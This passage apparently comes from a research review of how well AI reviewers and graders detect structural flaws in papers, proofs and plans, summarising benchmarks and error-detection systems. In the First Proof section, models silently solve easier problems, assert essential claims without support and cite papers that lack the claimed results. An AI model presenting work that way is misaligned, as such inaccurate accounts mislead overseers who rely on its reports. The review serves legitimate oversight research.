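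| General issues | A typo | The methods and results disagree, or the paper mentions evidence it doesn't contain | The abstract contradicts the text, or a claim goes far beyond the evidence |

Every paper had a clean copy and three damaged copies. Each damaged copy contained one error of every type, except that one paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. One of the twelve reviewers was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It combines models from three companies and has separate modules that check citations using retrieved papers, mathematics using computer algebra, and numbers using code.

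They also tested three general models with two prompts. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one contained nearly 6,000 words of instructions based on Skepthical's own. The table shows the share of general issues and of all errors that each system found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| System | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|
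| Skepthical | 82.2%, 84.4% | 70.6%, 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 72.7%, 84.4% | 61.3%, 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 66.7%, 68.9% | 60.5%, 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 58.1%, 68.9% | 53.3%, 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 48.8%, 66.7% | 36.7%, 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 35.6%, 57.8% | 37.3%, 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 26.7%, 28.9% | 11.9%, 11.1% |

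General issues are the closest of the four types to structural flaws, and the best systems found more than 80% of them, but this figure includes typos. The issues were graded as subtle (typos), clear (disagreements between methods and results) or blatant (outright contradictions and extravagant claims). In astrophysics, reviewers that found a meaningful number of errors caught on average 54% of the subtle issues, 41% of the clear ones and 69% of the blatant ones. In machine learning, the averages were 71%, 45% and 81%.

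The AI reviewers usually noticed when an abstract contradicted the text, which requires comparing two distant passages. This counts against any simple rule that AI reviewers see only errors within a single line. It doesn't establish that they are equally good at catching both kinds of error, because Zubeldia and colleagues designed the severity levels to be comparable within each type but not between types. A blatant contradiction and a blatant numerical error may therefore differ in difficulty.

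The long prompt helped most with errors that a model can check by calculation. On the astrophysics papers, it raised Claude's detection of mathematical errors from 32.5% to 55.0%, but Claude's gain on general issues was smaller and could have been due to chance. On the machine learning papers, however, GPT-5.5 and Gemini both improved significantly on general issues.

A 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for, with a brief example of each, produced most of the overall gain, but its effects on general issues were mixed. In the astrophysics papers, Gemini found 11.1% of the general issues with this prompt, compared with 26.7% when simply asked for a referee report. Each field had only 45 general issues, so this could be partly noise, but a short checklist might also draw a reviewer's attention towards sums and equations and away from the argument.

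The long prompt also came close to describing the planted errors. It includes instructions to look for sweeping generalizations and for evidence that the paper mentions but doesn't contain, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of both kinds. They had fixed Skepthical's design the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have adapted it to those papers. But an overseer won't usually know in advance which kinds of flaw a paper contains. The short prompt has no such hints, so GPT-5.5's 67% and 69% are the more informative figures.

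Skepthical also raised few false positives. On the clean copies, a panel of models judged 2.8% of its objections in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning to be clearly false. Across the stronger systems, about 3% of objections about general issues were false, compared with 30% of objections about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But the panel's members often disagreed about false positives, and nobody compared those verdicts with a person's. The panel's verdicts on detection were more dependable. A person checked them for one paper and agreed in 127 of 132 cases.

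Skepthical's reviews also provide some evidence about local checks. Its mathematics module extracts important statements and tests them one at a time, but it found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors reported in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews. Models that read the whole paper found most of the others. The numbers module did better, finding 27 of 36, and nearly all the errors it missed were in statements it had not selected. A system that tests selected statements can judge each one correctly and still miss errors in the statements it leaves out.

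### When nothing in the text is wrong

Zubeldia and colleagues limited their test to objective errors that can be traced to one place. They accepted an edit only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once in the source. They left the rest of the paper unchanged, so if they altered the abstract, the correct text in the body still contradicted it. A reviewer could catch the error by comparing the two passages.

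Many structural flaws create no such conflict. If a drug trial has no control group, its description of the patients may be accurate, its measurements correct and its conclusion consistent with them. The reader has to think of a comparison that the researchers never made. Likewise, the faulty proof that n² ≥ 2n omits the case n = 1. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because such judgments are hard to quantify and often have no agreed answer.

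This makes their benchmark easier to score, but it leaves out much of what reconstruction is meant to catch. A reviewer could find every planted contradiction and still accept a paper whose experiments could never have supported its conclusion.

Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers partly share this limitation, since an altered result often conflicts with a conclusion left in the text. Altered findings can be closer to natural structural flaws. To object when a paper presents a correlation as a cause, a reviewer has to know what kind of experiment would have established the cause.

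The two studies also planted very different exaggerations. Zubeldia and colleagues took one astrophysics paper about a single kind of system and added a claim about all similar systems, whatever their surroundings or masses. Dycke and Gurevych changed a claim of outperforming certain earlier systems to "outperforms all existing models", which many readers would pass over as ordinary enthusiasm. It isn't surprising that reviewers noticed the first kind more often.

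### Listing errors instead of writing a review

Xi and colleagues studied error-finding separately from review-writing. They had a language model list the main claims of papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The model then rewrote one or more passages in each paper to add a conceptual mistake that undermined a claim and that a reader could detect from the text alone. People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be genuine scientific errors.

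The final set contains 713 planted errors. Five models each received the altered papers and returned up to ten passages, ranked by how serious the error seemed. A model succeeded if any of these passages matched the planted error.

| Model | Error among the top three | Error among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
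| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5's top ten passages contained twice as many of the errors as its top three. Someone who read only the top three would therefore miss about half of the errors it found that undermined a central claim. The scoring was also generous in that a model had to point to the right passage but didn't have to explain what was wrong with it.

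Xi and colleagues made the task harder by discarding any error that the model which planted it judged too easy or could find again when asked. Only 7% of GPT 5's candidate errors passed this filter, compared with 39% of Gemini's. The scores therefore measure performance on errors that one strong model had already missed, and are weak evidence of how many errors of ordinary difficulty a reviewer would catch.

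*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors, which are less artificial than planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, 59 of which led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The models received the text and images of each paper and had to list its errors with their locations.

OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, did best. On average it found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. With four attempts at each paper, it found 37.8% of the errors at least once. Son and colleagues observed that models rarely found the same errors on repeated runs, so one failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't find an error.

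The 6.1% figure may understate how often o3 was right, because Son and colleagues counted every objection not on their list as false. Based on case studies, they argue that the models were unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list. But some of the apparent false positives in Huang and colleagues' experiment with proofs were real errors, so unlisted objections are worth checking.

SPOT provides little evidence about structural flaws. It includes 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 mismatches in data, but only 2 errors in the setup of an experiment. One reason is that Son and colleagues included an error only if the complaint identified a particular section, figure, equation or table and the authors admitted the mistake. Authors may concede that they used an image twice, but they are more likely to defend an inference that someone else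 finds too strong. A collection of admitted errors will therefore contain few disputes about whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Why the results disagree

The best detection rates range from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and Dycke and Gurevych found no reaction, but these studies measured different things.

| Study | Flaws | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dycke and Gurevych | Broken support for conclusions and findings | Write a review | No significant change in the reviews |
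| Fang and colleagues | The same | Write a review | 27% reported |
| Xi and colleagues | Errors that undermine a main claim, without the easy ones | List up to ten passages | 39% located |
| Son and colleagues | Errors that authors acknowledged | List errors | 21% found |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | General issues, from typos to contradictions | Write a review, with or without detailed instructions | 82% and 84% found |

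Stronger models clearly do better. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 67% of the general issues in the astrophysics papers, while OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 4% of the same issues. Small models trained on reviews also did poorly in Fang and colleagues' test, apart from ProReviewer and ReviewRL. Dycke and Gurevych's results for mid-2025 systems therefore may not hold for the best later ones.

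But the age of the models can't fully explain the results. Zubeldia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when both were current, and with the short prompt the two models' detection rates for general issues in astrophysics differed by 40 percentage points. None of these five studies ran GPT-5.5 or Skepthical on the altered papers that Dycke and Gurevych released, which would be a simple way to separate the effect of newer models from that of easier errors.

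The choice of errors could explain much of the remaining gap. Zubeldia and colleagues included typos and blatant contradictions, while Xi and colleagues removed any errors that were easy to find. The same model reviewing the same papers would score very differently on these two sets of errors.

What a reviewer finds also depends on what it is asked to produce. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 13 short papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked specifically for errors. A review has to cover novelty, clarity and comparisons with other work, which leaves less space for flaws in the reasoning. ProReviewer's log shows how a reviewer can notice such a flaw and still leave it out.

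An overseer deciding whether to rely on a paper should therefore start by asking the AI system for flaws that would overturn the paper's conclusion, rather than for a review. The overseer should also read any notes the system kept. Both steps will turn up more false positives, so someone will have to check the reported flaws against the paper.

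## Do AI graders notice when a proof fails as a whole?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a research paper's evidence supports its conclusion. There is less room for disagreement about proofs, although experts still differ over how much an author may leave out. AI models also write many faulty proofs, so researchers can test AI graders on those instead of inserting errors themselves.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The mathematician who posed each question then commented on the best AI answers.

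### A surface whose pieces don't fit together

Question 8 concerns a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, with exactly four meeting at every vertex. Every face satisfies a certain geometric condition, and the question is whether one can always smooth the surface without violating that condition.

The two best AI answers began well by showing how to smooth the surface near any single vertex, using essentially the same argument as the human solution. They then had to join the smoothed pieces into one surface. Similarly, a carpenter rounding off a wooden box may shape the corners perfectly with one tool and the edges with another, but the curves also have to match where an edge meets a corner.

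Neither answer dealt with this correctly. One claimed that you can choose a region around every edge and every vertex so that no edge region overlaps a vertex region. But an edge ends at a vertex, so any region around the whole edge includes points near that vertex. The other smoothed the vertices first, which changed the surface along the edges, and then used a method for the edges that no longer applied to their new shape.

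Mohammed Abouzaid, who posed the question, knew there had to be a gap before he found either error. The answers moved each vertex and each edge into a standard position without addressing whether these choices were compatible. Abouzaid identified the claim about separate regions only after careful reading.

The structural flaw was therefore easier for this expert to see than the false line behind it. Someone checking line by line could also have caught the claim about separate regions, since it is false on its own. The error in the other answer is harder to catch that way, because smoothing the vertices and the method for edges are both legitimate, but the smoothing removes a condition that the edge method needs.

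Both answers can be repaired with long calculations. The flaw was in the proof rather than the conclusion, so a grader who checked only the final answer would have missed it.

### Knowing that a proof must be wrong

Experts found other failures the same way, by asking what a correct proof would need. Question 4 concerns an inequality for pairs of polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so a correct proof must use the fact that the roots are real. ChatGPT's attempt did not, and Nikhil Srivastava, who posed the question, concluded that its strategy could not succeed.

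The AI answers to Question 7 tried to prove that a certain kind of group could not arise from a certain kind of space, using only two general properties of the space. Shmuel Weinberger pointed to known examples that have both properties and such a group, so no argument from those properties alone can be right. He also identified the false lemma, which implies that some point stays fixed when the number line slides along by one unit, even though every point moves.

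These objections resemble "One of your steps must be wrong," which gave honest debaters so much trouble in Barnes and Christiano's work. They are more convincing because a judge can check the reason behind them. A condition the proof never uses, or an example the argument would wrongly exclude, is evidence against the whole proof even if nobody has found the bad step.

The mathematicians had an advantage that most overseers lack, since they had already solved the problems and knew where the difficulty was.

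### False premises and easier problems

Question 1 is about a probability distribution from quantum field theory. It asks whether the same events have probability zero after shifting every outcome by a fixed smooth function. The answer is no. In some attempts, the model falsely assumed that this distribution is equivalent to a much simpler one. Martin Hairer, who posed the question, notes that the model then correctly deduced the wrong answer from that assumption. A line-by-line check of the deduction would have found no error.

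The best answer to Question 2 relied on a supposedly standard existence result that, according to Paul Nelson, never holds. Nelson had already worked out that the strategy could not succeed, and found the error by looking for the first statement stronger than what is generally true. As with Question 8, understanding the whole argument made the search for the specific error much shorter.

Other attempts at Question 2 solved an easier problem whose solution is well known. The question asks for a single function that works in every case, but these attempts used a different function for each case. Some included a note that the result was weaker than the one requested, but others did not.

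The task in Question 3 is to find a random process that settles into a particular distribution, without defining the process by that distribution's own formula. The best AI answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that takes the formula as input and works for any distribution. Other answers replaced the polynomials in the question with related ones for which Lauren Williams, who posed the question, and two colleagues had already published a solution.

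An answer that proves something other than what the question asked may still be correct in every line. To notice this, the grader has to work out what the answer proves and compare it with the question, including the conditions that make the question hard.

Not all the answers failed. The best answer to Question 9 was essentially correct, and Tamara Kolda judged the best answer to Question 10 better than the human solution because it needed less computation.

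### Sorting the failures

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sort the failures in *First Proof* into four groups:

- Invented citations.
- Essential claims asserted without proof or citation, which they call premise smuggling.
- Easier problems silently substituted for the original.
- Local steps that are correct but don't fit together.

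Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then looked for invented citations and unsupported claims in eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the ones in *First Proof*. All eight failed. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, but they found at least one unsupported essential claim in every proof. Checking references would not have exposed these claims because the proofs gave none for them.

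They also built an automatic detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks another model whether the sentence makes an essential claim without support. All five claims it flagged were real problems, but it caught only four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase. In one of them, Gemini applied a real theorem to a situation it doesn't cover. The detector checks only about 300 characters around each phrase, so it can't compare a theorem's conditions with assumptions made elsewhere in the proof.

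These numbers don't show how common each failure is. The eight proofs answer only three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because *First Proof* had already reported invented citations or unsupported claims there. Only one person judged the proofs. The detectors didn't check for substituted problems or steps that don't fit together, which are the clearest structural flaws of the four.

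### What the referees noticed in June

A second set of ten problems was graded more formally. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that 30 experts reviewed 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

The referees often found that the AI solutions explained routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. If a proof has forty careful routine lines and one that skips the main difficulty, a line-by-line grader will confirm the forty and may treat the gap as one small fault.

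The organizers also asked the referees to judge how much a gap matters by imagining a mathematician from the field fixing it. If a referee was so confident in the fix that nobody would need to review it, the solution needed only minor revisions and passed. Otherwise, it needed major revisions and did not pass. By this test, the gaps in the answers to Question 8 would probably have been major, since someone would have to check the long calculations needed to repair them.

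### Model graders and human experts

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares AI graders with human experts on university mathematics. Five models tried to prove 272 results from ten subjects, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight evaluators with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more was a pass. Seven AI models also graded the proofs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had written some of them.

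The table shows results for the human experts and three of the AI graders. A flawed proof here means one that the experts did not pass.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | None, by definition |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed nearly the same share of proofs as the experts did, but it passed about 40% of the flawed ones and rejected 12.3% of the good ones. These mistakes partly cancelled out in the overall pass rate, which is therefore a poor guide to whether a grader can recognize a flawed proof.

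The differences also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, which often requires constructing a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 higher. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were at most 0.18 too high in any subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted routine steps left unstated, while the models marked proofs down unless every derivation was written out.

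According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the experts marked proofs down for broken logical dependencies, missing assumptions and false premises, but the AI graders often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. For example, one graph theory proof assumed the correspondence it was supposed to construct and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. A proof about algorithms assumed that a graph was finite so that its induction would end. The experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 points for such shortcuts.

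This supports the worry that AI graders overlook structural flaws, but the evidence is mostly descriptive. Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how often the graders caught each type of flaw. We also can't tell from a generous score whether the grader missed a gap or noticed it and judged it minor.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter instructions to penalize advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its scores and the experts' scores barely changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that detailed instructions have little effect on the grader. But the experts had graded by the original, less strict standard, so a model that followed the new instructions perfectly might have agreed with the experts less.

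### When the framework looks right

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofGrader, which uses OpenAI's o3 to mark competition proofs from 0 to 7. ProofGrader receives a correct solution and a marking scheme, grades each proof five times and combines the results. On 435 proofs, its marks differed from experts' marks by an average of 0.93 points.

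Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five grades were off by two points or more. Some proofs got too much credit because they had the expected sections and lemmas, even though the central claim was false. One proof claimed that a certain function is never negative, but direct counterexamples show that it can be, so the whole argument fails. ProofGrader often treated such errors as missing justification and gave partial credit.

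Here the grader paid attention to the overall plan and missed a false line. Trying a few numbers, an ordinary local check, would have helped more than rechecking the structure.

Another proof used an elaborate system of paths and heights without showing that the paths don't cross or that the resulting order is consistent. ProofGrader tended to reward such frameworks without checking the conditions they depend on. Question 8 had a similar failure, where each piece had a standard form but nobody had checked that the pieces were compatible. Reconstructing an argument requires listing the conditions it depends on, as well as recognizing its general shape.

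ProofGrader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. Sometimes a model tried one approach, abandoned it and then gave a correct proof. The experts graded the final proof, but ProofGrader also deducted points for mistakes in the abandoned attempt. A grader that had worked out which parts the conclusion depended on would have ignored that attempt. In another case, a mislabelled point led ProofGrader to treat a long series of later steps as unproven.

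Giving o3 the marking scheme and the correct solution reduced the average error of a single grade from 1.68 points to 0.96. Without them, o3 called a proof for one Putnam competition problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements between the two versions of the grader, and 80% involved a sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors.

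A marking scheme lists the main steps of a proof and how much each one matters, so it gives the grader part of a reconstruction. An overseer checking new research won't have a marking scheme. The 50 cases don't show whether false lines or structural flaws are more common, because Ma and colleagues selected the cases for large disagreements and didn't count each type.

### Which flaws do stronger graders miss?

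*AdvancedMathBench*, published in July 2026, includes a test for graders with 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts marked the first fatal error in each flawed proof and any smaller, fixable errors before it.

One of the proofs contains both kinds of error. It is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, because the proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. Similar reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer. Any integer above 1 has a larger square, so it can't be the largest, which leaves only 1. This wrongly assumes that there is a largest integer.

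If the experts had marked only the first error, they would have recorded the harmless sign mistake and left out the reason the proof fails.

*AdvancedMathBench* classifies the flaws in proofs that two graders wrongly accepted. The graders are GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting and the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
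| Incomplete argument, such as an omitted case | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

*AdvancedMathBench* groups most of these flaws as "reasoning" or "structural" errors, which make up 88% of GPT-5.5's misses. The paper suggests that graders struggle with flaws that require checking the whole proof. But those groups include calculation errors and wrong references, which a local check can catch. The counts also don't show how many proofs with each type of flaw the graders rejected. If most flawed proofs contained a logical leap, leaps would account for most of the misses even if every type of flaw were equally easy to spot.

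The two columns are more informative together, because both models graded the same proofs. Incomplete arguments, misread problems and circular reasoning are fairly clearly structural flaws. Intern-S2 missed 84 of these and GPT-5.5 missed 28, two-thirds fewer. Intern-S2 missed 60 calculation errors, false statements and wrong references, and GPT-5.5 missed 31, about half as many. GPT-5.5 also missed about half as many logical leaps, but these could belong in either group, since a leap may skip a small deduction or the main part of the proof.

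On these proofs, the stronger grader improved at least as much on structural flaws as on local errors. If better models only became better at checking lines, we would expect more improvement on local errors. The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, rejecting 95 sound proofs compared with 17 for Intern-S2, so it may have rejected some flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Proofs also counted as flawed if they had small, fixable errors, some of which a grader might reasonably have ignored.

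Graders often rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 out of 100 when the scoring also counted its reasons, even though a rejection for a poor reason still earned half marks. An overseer who saw only the verdicts would overestimate how well the model had understood the proofs.

### When is a gap serious enough?

A strict grader can waste valuable work by rejecting sound proofs over trivial gaps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) therefore limits how many valid solutions a grader may reject, and aims to have it reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. The paper describes OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints.

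OSVerify separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they matter. One model looks for errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full solution in view. A validator then considers each proposed error separately and asks two questions:

1. Is the error real? If not, the validator dismisses it.
2. Does it invalidate the solution? If so, the error is substantial. If not, it is minor.

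OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error and scores the error by the fraction of runs that label it "substantial". An error labeled substantial in 12 runs scores 0.75. The solution's score is the highest of its error scores, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a chosen threshold. Because the error scores aren't added together, a solution isn't rejected just for having many minor errors, though one substantial error can be enough.

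The rule leaves the validator to decide the main question, whether the solution survives without the faulty step. The referees in *First Proof Second Batch* consider a more concrete question, whether someone would need to review the repair. The two standards can give different results, since a gap that takes pages of calculation to fill may leave the conclusion true but the written proof inadequate.

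Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on answers to the original *First Proof* questions, among other problems. They used older, weaker models to imitate grading problems that are too hard for the grader. With gpt-oss-120b and at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, repeated votes on whole solutions caught 35.9% of the invalid ones, while OSVerify caught 58.0%. Training the validator raised OSVerify's rate to 62.3%.

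The effect on an expert's workload depends on how rare valid solutions are. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of invalid solutions rejected and F the share of valid solutions rejected, the expert reads on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

solutions for each valid one found. Suppose that 5% of solutions are valid and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of those. The expert would read about 14 solutions per valid one with voting and about 9 with the untrained version of OSVerify, compared with 20 without a grader.

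Nie and colleagues chose the threshold using the same solutions they measured performance on, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, the untrained version passed 42% of the invalid answers to research-level questions, and an expert would still have to find the flaws in those.

### Results for newer models

Newer graders still accept flawed proofs, though less often in some cases. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.2 accepted 35% of the flawed proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted 27%. GPT-5.5 also accepted more of the sound proofs, 79% compared with 67%, so its improvement didn't come from stricter grading. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, accepting 62% of the flawed proofs and 96% of the sound ones.

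*AdvancedMathBench* doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026. The best evidence about them comes from the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture. Nie and colleagues report that twelve rounds of review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro missed the error in the proof, and that human readers missed it too.

Newer systems have also judged difficult proofs correctly. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on more advanced models and combined it with a system that writes proofs. The combined system proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, an area of mathematics. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them.

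These individual cases don't show how often late-2026 graders make mistakes. Ma and colleagues' study predates these graders, so it isn't known whether they still trust an impressive framework as o3 did. Running them on the 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* would show whether they still overlook omitted cases and misread problems.

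## What happens with plans and philosophical arguments?

An overseer may also have to approve a plan, whose steps are actions instead of claims. In automated planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state of the world.

Suppose a tenant wants to move the furniture to a new house, clean the old flat and return the keys. At the start, the tenant and a van are at the flat, which is unlocked, and the tenant has the keys.

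| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the furniture into the van | Tenant and van are at the flat | Furniture is in the van |
| 2. Lock the flat and give the keys to the landlord | Tenant is at the flat with the keys | Flat is locked, landlord has the keys |
| 3. Drive to the new house | Tenant is with the van | Tenant and van are at the new house |
| 4. Unload the furniture | Furniture is in the van, at the new house | Furniture is in the new house |
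| 5. Drive back and clean the flat | Flat is unlocked, or tenant has the keys | Flat is clean |

Every action is sensible, and together they seem to achieve all three aims. But step 2 locks the tenant out, so step 5 is impossible. Comparing step 5 with step 4 doesn't reveal the problem. Moving step 2 to the end solves it.

A plan validator is a program that finds such flaws by tracking the state. Beginning with the starting state, it checks each action's preconditions against the current state, then updates the state with that action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. Here, the flat is locked and the landlord has the keys after step 2. Steps 3 and 4 don't change that, so the validator rejects step 5.

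Each of these tests is a local check, because it compares one action with a list of facts. The validator can still find a structural flaw because the list contains everything about the earlier steps that a later step depends on. Formal plans therefore avoid Wentworth's objection to factored cognition, which was that people often have no such short description to pass on.

### GPT-4 as a critic of plans

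Early tests of language models as plan critics went badly. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a simple puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then, in a separate role, criticized it, repeating this until the critic approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. It solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when VAL, a standard plan validator, replaced the GPT-4 critic.

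The GPT-4 critic approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. This overstates how often it would approve a bad plan. The process stopped as soon as the critic approved any plan, so the wrong plans left at the end were mostly ones it had failed to catch.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) report a lower rate in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans, accepting 64 of the 345 invalid ones and rejecting 24 of the 155 valid ones. (These counts imply 82% accuracy, but the paper gives 72%, so the rates are only approximate.) In a version of the puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Its accuracy was still 80%, because most of the plans were invalid and it rejected nearly all of them.

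GPT-4's written critiques were often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held, which is the part of the task that requires tracking the state.

Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of a critique matters little as long as the verdict is right. Their Blocksworld results don't fit this claim well. GPT-4 eventually solved 60% of the problems when the feedback from VAL was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback also identified the first action that failed. Making 25 fresh attempts and using VAL to pick out a valid one solved 72%.

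### Instructions to track the state

Later work got much better results from self-critique. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, as both planner and critic. Its success rate on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it critiqued each plan five times and decided the verdict by vote. With a validator as the critic, the success rate was 91.5%.

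The critic's instructions made much of the difference. They described the validator's procedure in words: look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the instructions one after another and tested each version on 1,000 harder problems. The first attempt solved about 56% of these problems.

| Instructions to the critic | Problems solved |
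|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle, three-part procedure, check every action | 79.5% |
| No rules | 74.4% |
| No rules or procedure | 64.0% |
| No rules, procedure or instruction to check every action | 57.5% |

Removing the procedure caused the largest drop. This is evidence against the idea that going step by step makes a reviewer miss structural flaws. A critic that goes through the steps in order can find a conflict between distant steps if it keeps track of the relevant facts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of checking preconditions from that of writing down the state.

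Newer models also write much better plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. VAL confirmed every solution, including some with more than 200 steps. Writing such a plan is hard without tracking the state somehow, so GPT-4's failures are a poor guide to current models. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test the models as critics, though.

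### Plans in ordinary language

VAL can check a plan only if someone has written the rules, the starting state and the goal in a formal language. Most plans that people write aren't in that form. A language model can translate them, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which most translations were grammatical but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, VAL's result is correct only for the mistranslated problem.

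Without a validator, the reviewer has to work out what each step needs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill by giving twelve models tasks that no plan could accomplish. All twelve did better when the requirements were contradictory than when essential information was missing. GPT-5 refused 80% of the contradictory tasks and 40% of those with missing information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%.

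A planner can find a contradiction by comparing statements in the text, but can discover missing information only by asking what the plan requires. The result therefore fits the worry about omitted premises, but the models were writing plans, not reviewing them. Some may have noticed that information was missing and guessed.

*VerifyLLM* (2025), a study of household robots, provides weaker evidence about omissions. Small language models left out an average of 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, and three standard ways of checking the plans did not reduce that number.

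Criticism can still improve a plan written in ordinary language. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a critic with a list of common errors raised the share of a model's plans judged correct from 22% to 60%. Another language model judged the plans, and its scores may overstate the benefit. In a separate test, one round of criticism raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 35% to 65.5%, but the average reward of an agent carrying out the plans rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

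### Flaws in proposed experiments

A proposal for an experiment is also a plan, and no program can validate it. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and introduced a flaw into each with a small change. The typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the change affected about 2% of the text. Some of the changes removed the conditions under which the method could be useful. For example, a team might remove all the errors from its data and then use that data to test a method for correcting errors. As in the tenant's plan, an early choice defeats a later purpose.

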